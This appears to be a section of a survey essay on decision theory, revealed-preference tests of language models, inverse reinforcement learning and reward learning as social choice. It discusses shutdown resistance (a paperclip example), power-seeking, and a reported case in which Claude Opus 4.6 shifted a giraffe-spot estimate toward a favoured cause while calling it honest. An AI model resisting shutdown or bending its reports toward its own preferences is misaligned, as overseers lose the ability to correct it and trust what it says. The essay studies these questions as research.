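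An agent with complete preferences could be indifferent between a short run and a long one, but adding one paperclip to the long run would make the agent prefer it. If its preferences were incomplete, it could still have no preference between the two runs after that change. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer five paperclips to four if both runs last a day, but it would have no preference between any one-day run and any two-day run, however many paperclips each produced.

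To train this behaviour, developers would give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and hide its earlier choices from it. The agent would then do best by choosing between lengths at random. Thornley and his colleagues found that the method worked well on simple reinforcement-learning agents, though large language models are far more complicated.

Outside the simplest settings, such an agent can't be certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, there is some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley compares the agent to a customer who gets a free ice cream in a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, the agent won't give anything up to change how long it is likely to run, so it won't resist shutdown, even at random.

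In one of his examples, the agent cares only about paperclips and can give up one paperclip now to make a late shutdown more likely.

| | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in either case, so it doesn't resist.

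The agent can still make investments. Thornley derives a further rule, under which the agent prefers option X to option Y when Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ). Here Xᵢ is what X offers if the run has length i, and uᵢ is an ordinary utility function for runs of that length. Suppose the agent earns money for its user, values each dollar equally at every run length, and faces either a short run or a long one. It can take $1 now, or invest it and have $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. It would still invest if an early shutdown were 99 per cent likely, even though the user would then get three cents on average instead of a dollar. Developers can choose how much weight each length gets, but the agent won't adjust those weights when the chance of shutdown changes.

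Thornley admits some exceptions. The agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site was convenient, which is a good reason to have several buttons. It might also take surviving after resisting as a sign that it is powerful, and so expect 10 paperclips from a late shutdown instead of 2. Resisting would then score 10 against 4 under the summing rule. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, and so almost always fail, because surviving with little effort would be an even better sign of power.

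### Would a maximiser seek power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) doubts the coherence arguments but assumes that agents maximise expected utility, to see what follows about power. In his model, an agent is more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. He assumes we know nothing about the agent's goals, so he treats its utility function as random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

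If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. This partly supports Omohundro's claim about survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had the same one by staying alive and doing nothing. The result doesn't apply to Thornley's agents, which aren't ordinary maximisers.

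Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent will probably do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. We can't say which position a random agent would choose without knowing more about its goals.

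Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, and Tarsney leaves open whether training will produce AIs with little interest in power. His results are most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, enough to bring about nearly any outcome it wanted. Almost any maximiser would have reason to seek such power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would greatly set back its goals. If AIs exist among many others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want, so instrumental convergence is much less useful for predicting what they will do.

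## Do language models behave as if they had utility functions?

Tarsney's results predict little about an AI unless we know something about its goals. Since 2025, researchers have tried to learn about language models' goals by asking the models to make thousands of choices and checking whether a utility function fits the answers.

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying preferences through what people buy, an approach economists call revealed preference. A shopper who buys pears when she could have afforded apples reveals that she prefers pears. If she buys apples the next week, when she could still have afforded pears, no fixed ranking explains both purchases. The shopper pays for her fruit and eats it, but a language model that picks between two imaginary outcomes gives up nothing and gets nothing, so its answers are closer to survey replies.

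### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or seeing global poverty fall by 10 per cent. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the options, to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

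There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about a selection and concentrated on close calls. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

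where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a horse has a mean utility 0.8 higher than a kayak's, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.8), so the model should choose the horse about 79 per cent of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict answers that the researchers held back, one ranking with some wavering is a good description of the model's choices.

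Utility functions described models' preferences better as the models became more capable. The largest models had circular preferences, like the wire buyer's, in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that answered at random.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between gambles. Thurstonian utilities depend on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, so they may not predict how it values a gamble. Mazeika and colleagues tested this separately and found that the gap between a gamble's expected utility and the utility they fitted to the gamble itself was smaller in more capable models.

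They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

The models' choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fit the textbook agent less well. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to, and other models came closer to this pattern the more capable they were. Bellman's method uses a constant discount rate. Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It would take $1,000 today over $1,080 next month, because the later payment is worth only $982 to it. But it would prefer $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. If it applied the same rule a year later, it would choose the $1,000 instead.

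### Prices on human lives

Fitted utilities also give exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each country. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues calculated roughly this rate for GPT-4o. Using the same method, they found that it valued one atheist's life as much as about ten Christians' lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o never stated these rates and might have denied them if asked.

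On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The curve might partly reflect how easily GPT-4o told two quantities apart, since the method infers utility from how reliably a model chooses one option over another.

Newer models showed similar valuations. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about a 2026 experiment, describes models that ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa far above western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

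Mazeika and colleagues also compared the fitted utilities with Omohundro's predictions. More capable models tended to be more averse to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. They were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though the researchers did not find that any model actively resisted such changes.

### How consistent are the answers?

The coherence arguments suggest that more capable AIs will be more consistent, and the first results seemed to support this. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a harder test of consistency, checking whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B.

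They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used an AI to write seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best with the original in the middle. After checking the order, they kept 100 of these sets. They then had each model choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 series of seven choice rates for each model, and a series passed if the rate at which the model chose the version never fell as the version improved.

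On average, 59.5 per cent of the series passed across 16 set-ups, some of which used the same model with its step-by-step reasoning on or off. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1 per cent. In one failed series, described by MINT, the laboratory that ran the study, the Chinese model GLM-4.5 twice became less likely to choose an option over saving an alligator when the option improved. Yet when models were asked to compare two options from the same series directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

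A single small dip in the choice rate is enough to fail a series. If an agent's true chances of choosing two neighbouring rungs were 50 and 55 per cent, 20 trials of each would show a dip nearly a third of the time. Chance probably explains only some of the failures, because the researchers used a setting that removes most randomness from the answers. A model can also pass by choosing the alternative every time, regardless of the improvements. Opus 4.6's choice rates were notably flat, which may have helped its score.

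Improving an option usually made a model more likely to choose it, and this trend was statistically reliable in 77 per cent of series. The models therefore tended to prefer better options, but often did not rank them in an exact order. Larger models were not always more consistent, for example among the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| GPT-5.4 version | Series passed, reasoning off | Series passed, reasoning on |
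|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) questioned whether a single ranking with some noise is the right description of a model's preferences. They gave seven open models four sets of comparisons, including moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

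Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. If it used the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking, especially for the moral dilemmas.

Their main statistical test assumes that every option's utility is equally noisy, which Mazeika and colleagues' model does not require. The loop in GPT-OSS's answers is harder to reconcile with that model, because no Thurstonian model allows A to be usually chosen over B, B over C and C over A. But a language model that switches between rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also switched between rankings of American cities by population, placing Denver third in some and 41st in another, presumably because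 it was confused about Denver's population.

Results from other tests vary with what they measure. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1, where 1 means no cycles. But the models failed another common test, which requires that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge how much a particular person would pay for things such as flights and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This finding matters for AI shopping agents, though it concerns a customer's preferences rather than the model's own.

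In November 2026, *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of answers, but the models followed it at least nine times in ten in only eight sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a ranking that fitted 10 of its 12 sets.

### Do the rankings affect what a model does?

A consistent ranking of outcomes would matter much more for safety if a model worked to bring about the ones it ranked highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models do this. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices about lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species, and about political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out answers.

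They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model produced one entry for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for one it had ranked low. A panel of three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so the result is indistinguishable from chance.

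The models could have done better work, since adding a plea to try hard produced a piece that won 76.8 per cent of the time. The prospect of saving 1,000 people did not improve the work compared with no prize. When winning would fund a harmful cause, the work got worse, and the piece won only 40.5 per cent of the time against one written with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

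Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that these preferences do not motivate effort as wages do. The preferences could still affect other things, since a conscientious translator may work equally hard for clients she likes and dislikes. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models' values can affect their answers in other settings. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would give money to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one case, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. Its first estimate was 54 million, but it kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while a summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

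The giraffe estimate directly determined where the money went, whereas a better essay only improved the chance of winning a competition. A model's preference between the good and bad causes may also be stronger than its preference between two countries in a fitted ranking. However, Betley and colleagues also found in an exploratory experiment that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which conflicts with a general rule that preferences never affect effort.

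*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar split. Models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would earn.

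### A summary, a motive or an effect of the question?

Some of the order in the answers comes from the question format. Models may reply only A or B, with no option for having no preference, so their answers look complete even if their preferences are not. In close calls, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues treated this as indifference, but a model with a gap in its preferences could answer the same way. Telling the two apart would require a test like Thornley's, which adds a dollar to one option.

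Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models and argue that forced choices mix real preferences with effects of the format. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits when dividing money between themselves and someone else, but that hiding the social context shifted their choices. But the particular wording can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o's fitted utilities barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or placed them after long passages of code.

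*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a pattern of activity inside a model that tracks its choices between tasks, even as different prompts change those choices. According to MATS, a research programme for alignment researchers, the team could also steer the model's choices with this pattern, even when the model was playing an evil character with preferences opposite to the usual assistant's. The pattern therefore seems to help produce the choices, but which outcomes the model prefers depends on the character it is playing.

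In the language models tested so far, a fitted utility function mainly summarizes answers to one kind of question, though it sometimes reflects something inside the model that affects its choices. We could treat it as a motive only if it also predicted what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. *An Economy of AI Agents* also cautions that language models learn from economics textbooks and may have picked up the textbook answers.

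### Why today's AIs are not paperclip maximisers

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that Bostrom's story of a paperclip maximiser fits language models badly, because they learn mostly by imitating human writing and so have roughly human goals in conversation. They have also become excellent at reasoning without becoming maximisers, and it is hard to imagine one using up the world's resources to recount a user's paperclips.

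The results above largely agree with this. A maximiser with one fixed goal would not change its ranking when it played a different character, and it would not write equally good essays whether or not winning advanced that goal.

Such systems could still be dangerous. As the AI Frontiers essay points out, humans have human goals and still fight wars over scarce resources. AIs with ordinary, varied goals could compete with people in the same way, and either side might attack because it expected the other to. Making each AI's goals more humane would not remove that danger, so the essay calls for laws and institutions that give both sides reasons to cooperate.

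The essay also argues that the comparison with paperclip maximisers could become more accurate, because developers now train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as maths problems. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games, learned in a similar way and found strategies that no human had taught it. The more a model learns from such rewards, the less its goals may resemble those of the people it first imitated.

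Training on long tasks could push in the same direction. If a model spends days writing a program and earns a reward only when the program works, training will favour whatever keeps it working towards that result. Results from GLM-4.5 hint that later training can make preferences more consistent. Only 10.1 per cent of its series passed Ajayi and colleagues' test after the first stage of training, compared with 79.5 per cent for the finished model with reasoning off. But the researchers scored the two versions differently, and the later training also taught the model to follow instructions. A model might also learn to stick to whatever goal its user gives it, which would make it persistent within each task without giving it a single goal of its own across tasks.

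## How does AI training measure and combine what people want?

Economists devised revealed preference to infer what people want from the choices they make, and AI researchers were using it to study people long before anyone fitted utility functions to language models. If a machine could learn what people want this way, programmers would not have to write down its goal in advance and risk choosing the wrong one, as they do in the paperclip maximiser thought experiment.

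### Inferring goals from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the best behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) reversed this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, assumes it is the best possible, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In an example from *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an engineer watches expert pilots fly a helicopter and tries to infer a reward function that would lead a machine to fly the same way.

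Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. The owner of the worn paperclip machine described earlier can repair it permanently by stopping it for an hour. Suppose an observer knows that she discounts each hour by a factor of 0.9, but not what the machine earns. If it earns w an hour when worn and r when repaired, running it worn for ever is worth 10w and repairing it is worth 9r. When she repairs it, the observer learns only that 9r is at least 10w. The machine could earn £4 an hour when worn and £10 when repaired, or £8 and £10. It could also earn nothing in either state, because she would then have no reason to prefer one choice over the other.

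Economists had a similar method. In 1987 John Rust estimated the costs behind a bus company manager's decisions about when to replace engines. Real decisions rarely fit any reward function perfectly, so Rust assumed that each option's utility included a random part that he couldn't observe. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that his approach and a common version of inverse reinforcement learning lead to the same formula, in which each choice's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value.

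Economics and reinforcement learning use estimates of what people want for different purposes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls economics an "inference culture", which tries to understand the world, and reinforcement learning a "control culture", which tries to act in it. An economist who misjudges what the bus manager wants makes a poor forecast, but a machine that makes the same mistake about its user will pursue the wrong goal.

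### Wants and mistakes

People also make mistakes, and not all of them are random. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every week. He might enjoy the excitement and be choosing well. He might want to be richer and overrate his chances. He might even want to save money and always do the opposite of what would help. All three explanations predict the same purchases.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the machine knows what the person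 would do in every situation.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. A person who pursues goals R with planner p behaves exactly like one who pursues the opposite goals, −R, with the planner reversed, and a computer program needs only a little extra code to describe the second person. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the man wants nothing and just buys tickets. A realistic account of human biases takes much longer to write down than these do.

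The machine therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and it can't get them from behaviour. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on when somebody else is being irrational. Many programs treat errors as random. Such a program would take the man's buying a ticket every week as strong evidence that he wanted the tickets, and might buy him more.

### Assistance games

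Inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as someone to observe, while *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats the person as a player in a game with the robot. In this game, now usually called an assistance game, the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with probabilities for what that function might be. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn the function and the human has a reason to teach it.

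Stuart Russell, who helped to develop these games, illustrates them with paperclips. A woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and her robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her, and one of each is worth 1. But the robot would take two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 3.2.

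*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, cautions that people may find it easier to do a task well than to work out which demonstration would teach a robot most. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games are also hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, presents a much faster method that doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an AI helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing the plan. The paper suggests that language models could be trained in a similar way, because current training favours single answers that people rate highly, which discourages clarifying questions. But the assistant still needs a model of how people behave, including assumptions about their mistakes.

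### Learning from comparisons

Most AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

The usual formula takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

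P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Only the difference between the rewards matters. If A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's, people should choose A over B about 70 per cent of the time. If B's reward is also 0.85 higher than C's, they should choose A over C about 85 per cent of the time.

Economists call this a random-utility model. In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to a weight, which here is exp(r). The economist Daniel McFadden later showed that people who always choose the option with the highest utility would follow Luce's rule if their utilities had a random part with a Gumbel distribution. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from the same assumption. The Thurstonian model that researchers fitted to language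 models' answers differs only in using a bell curve for the random part.

To fit the reward model, developers add up a loss over all the comparisons:

log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

A comparison adds 0.13 to the reward model's total loss if the model scored the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scored the winner two points below. Minimising this total makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the model. When developers then train the language model, they usually penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour, partly because an imperfect reward model becomes less reliable the harder they optimise for high scores.

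### One reward for many people

The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single true score. That is reasonable if annotators are checking arithmetic, but people who disagree about politics are not necessarily making errors. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that fitting one reward to people who disagree in this way amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win against the others.

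*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), sets out a short proof that the rewards rank responses by their average win rates, assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. When the model fits the comparisons as well as possible, the average win rate it predicts for each response equals the actual one. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so it also has a higher actual win rate.

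*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green.

| | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins, although a majority puts blue first. If we fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes, red's reward is 0.31 higher than blue's. The formula therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 per cent do. Further training can widen the gap. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward. With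 β at 10, a language model that was equally likely to say red or blue would end up saying red about 21 times as often as blue.

Green can't win, but including it changes the winner, because blue beats red by three votes to two when green isn't an option. In real training, the options are the responses the company happened to sample. Some may be near-copies, and adding more copies can change the scores. Annotators also have a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three blue supporters claimed to rank red last, blue would win with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red.

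There is a case for red winning. Everyone ranks it first or second, whereas two people rank blue last, and the Borda count tends to favour compromises that few people strongly oppose. But developers can change the voting rule without noticing. Many take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks responses by how many of these votes they win, so blue would come first.

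### Arrow and Harsanyi

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids all such problems. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking and also meet three conditions: always follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and let no single person dictate the result. The Borda count breaks the second condition, as the example with green showed.

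Deciding every pair by majority vote meets that condition but may not produce a ranking. Suppose Ana ranks red over blue over green, Bob ranks green over red over blue, and Carla ranks blue over green over red. Majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red. Although each person's ranking is consistent, the group's preferences are circular, like the wire buyer's, so no reward model can match them.

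John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem starts from utilities instead of rankings. If every person and the AI satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, then the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies this theorem as the main technical argument for combining preferences in alignment, and notes that it also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs.

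Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how much weight to give each person's utility. He argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial person should imagine being equally likely to be anyone. Even with equal weights, someone has to put different people's utilities on a common scale.

Rankings also leave out how much people care. Suppose the three blue supporters value blue at 1 and red at 0.9, while the two red supporters value red at 1 and blue at 0. Red has the higher total, 4.7 against 3. If the blue supporters instead value red at 0.1 and the red supporters value blue at 0.8, everyone's ranking stays the same, but blue has the higher total, 4.6 against 2.3. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from rich families and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. Training on their comparisons would make the chatbot mention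 the grants less, which would help most users slightly and harm poorer ones badly.

### When the reward model overrules everyone

The Borda count at least ranks one response above another if everyone prefers it. A real reward model may not, because it can't set each response's score independently of the others. It has to calculate scores from features of the text so that it can score responses that weren't in its training data.

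In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that score an answer by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. They proved that the Bradley–Terry method, and a wide class of similar ones, can score B above A even though every annotator prefers A. These methods can also fail to produce a ranking that has majority support on every pair, even when a different choice of weights would produce it.

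*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model ranks two responses in the opposite order from the annotator whose preferences it was fitted to. We can think of the features as detail and accuracy. Response X scores 1 for detail and 0 for accuracy, Y scores 0 for both, and Z scores −0.01 for detail and 0.01 for accuracy. An annotator who gives accuracy twice as much weight as detail prefers Z to Y. But if the reward model's weights can't exceed a certain size, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, because X differs so much from the other two. The model then scores Y above Z. Disagreements among several annotators can limit the weights in a similar way.

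These proofs show that failures are possible, but not that they are common. Halpern and colleagues describe the model with fixed features as a convenient special case, because developers often train the features too. But Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible reward models, including simple neural networks, can also contradict a preference that everyone shares.

### Repairs

Ge and colleagues proposed a rule that fills the ranking one place at a time. Each place goes to the response that wins the most pairwise contests among those that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that some set of weights could produce each annotator's own ranking.

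Hollender and Kraiczy would keep the usual fitting method and change the data. They proved that, under some further assumptions, a model with fixed features respects unanimity if its comparisons cover every kind of difference between responses evenly and all the differences are equally large, though it can still go against a majority. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, let each response's score depart from the formula and looked for the smallest departures that would satisfy the axioms. Developers can't calculate these departures for new responses, so a second version of the method also improves the formula. On one real dataset, this version broke the axioms about 16 per cent less often than the standard method.

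Adding more features to a reward model doesn't always improve its fit. Dong and colleagues found that richer features let the model distinguish more responses, but also expose more circular majorities, where most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no score can match. In their experiments, an intermediate level of detail often fit best.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a maximal lottery, which chooses probabilities for the answers so that no other set of probabilities would beat them in an average majority vote. It picks each colour a third of the time in the example with Ana, Bob and Carla, and always picks blue in the example with five voters. Developers can approximate it by training a language model to write responses that people prefer to those of a rival version of itself. Halpern and colleagues report that, under the Bradley–Terry model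 of choice, the maximal lottery has the best worst-case guarantee for total welfare of any rule that sees only anonymous comparisons. If a company asked each annotator for two comparisons instead of one and kept track of who gave them, it could in some settings learn enough to pursue other aims, such as protecting the worst off.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also start from separate estimates of each person's preferences. Their method maximises total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. They show that following the wishes of one randomly chosen person gives nobody a reason to lie, though it ignores everyone else's wishes on that occasion.

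### Are preferences the right target?

All these repairs assume that an AI should satisfy people's preferences once they have been combined properly. Tan and colleagues think this is the wrong goal, because people build their preferences out of values and reasons, and often have no settled way to weigh one value against another. Preferences also change. Someone may stop wanting things they are too poor to have, and for an AI that aims to satisfy preferences, changing them could be easier than satisfying them.

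Tan and colleagues add that annotators often don't report their own preferences. An annotator who marks a response as more harmful is applying a standard, and may have enjoyed reading the response. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of insult, counting their votes equally will teach the model to use it. They also borrow an argument from the Austrian economists, who held that no central planner could gather and process enough information to run an economy. An AI that tried to maximise the combined preferences of humanity would face the same problem.

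Tan and colleagues would instead align each AI with norms for its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for instance, admits when it is unsure what its user wants. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and refuses to harm others on the user's behalf. Tan and colleagues think companies already do some of this when they ask annotators to judge whether answers are helpful, harmless and truthful.

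One argument for keeping preferences, which Tan and colleagues concede, is that a single reward can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. Preferences also give users some protection against an assistant that claims to know better than they do. A preference-based method can address some of the critics' concerns too. For example, Wojtowicz and colleagues can limit harm to a minority while still using utilities.

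Norms don't remove the need to combine people's views either. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution for an AI results from combining people's preferences about principles. These principles can then conflict when the AI applies them. Hollender and Kraiczy treat helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as three voters, and their proofs still apply. A reward model could therefore give a higher score to an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than the alternative.

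## Is a badly specified goal like an incomplete contract?

After a company decides whose preferences its AI should serve and how to combine them, it still has to turn that decision into a reward. Economists have studied a similar problem with contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that rewards go wrong for many of the same reasons that contracts have gaps, and that designers should expect gaps in rewards rather than treat each one as a mistake.

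### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would specify what each side must do and receive in every possible situation, and would make a manager's interests match the owner's exactly. Ordinary agreements are far from complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete promise doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

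People writing a contract can't foresee every event that might affect it, and listing the unlikely ones often costs more than it's worth. They also leave out things that no court could check. For example, a factory owner may know that her manager neglects the machines but be unable to prove it. Sometimes both sides leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a judge decide. Since careful drafting can't remove all these gaps, economists look for the best incomplete contract.

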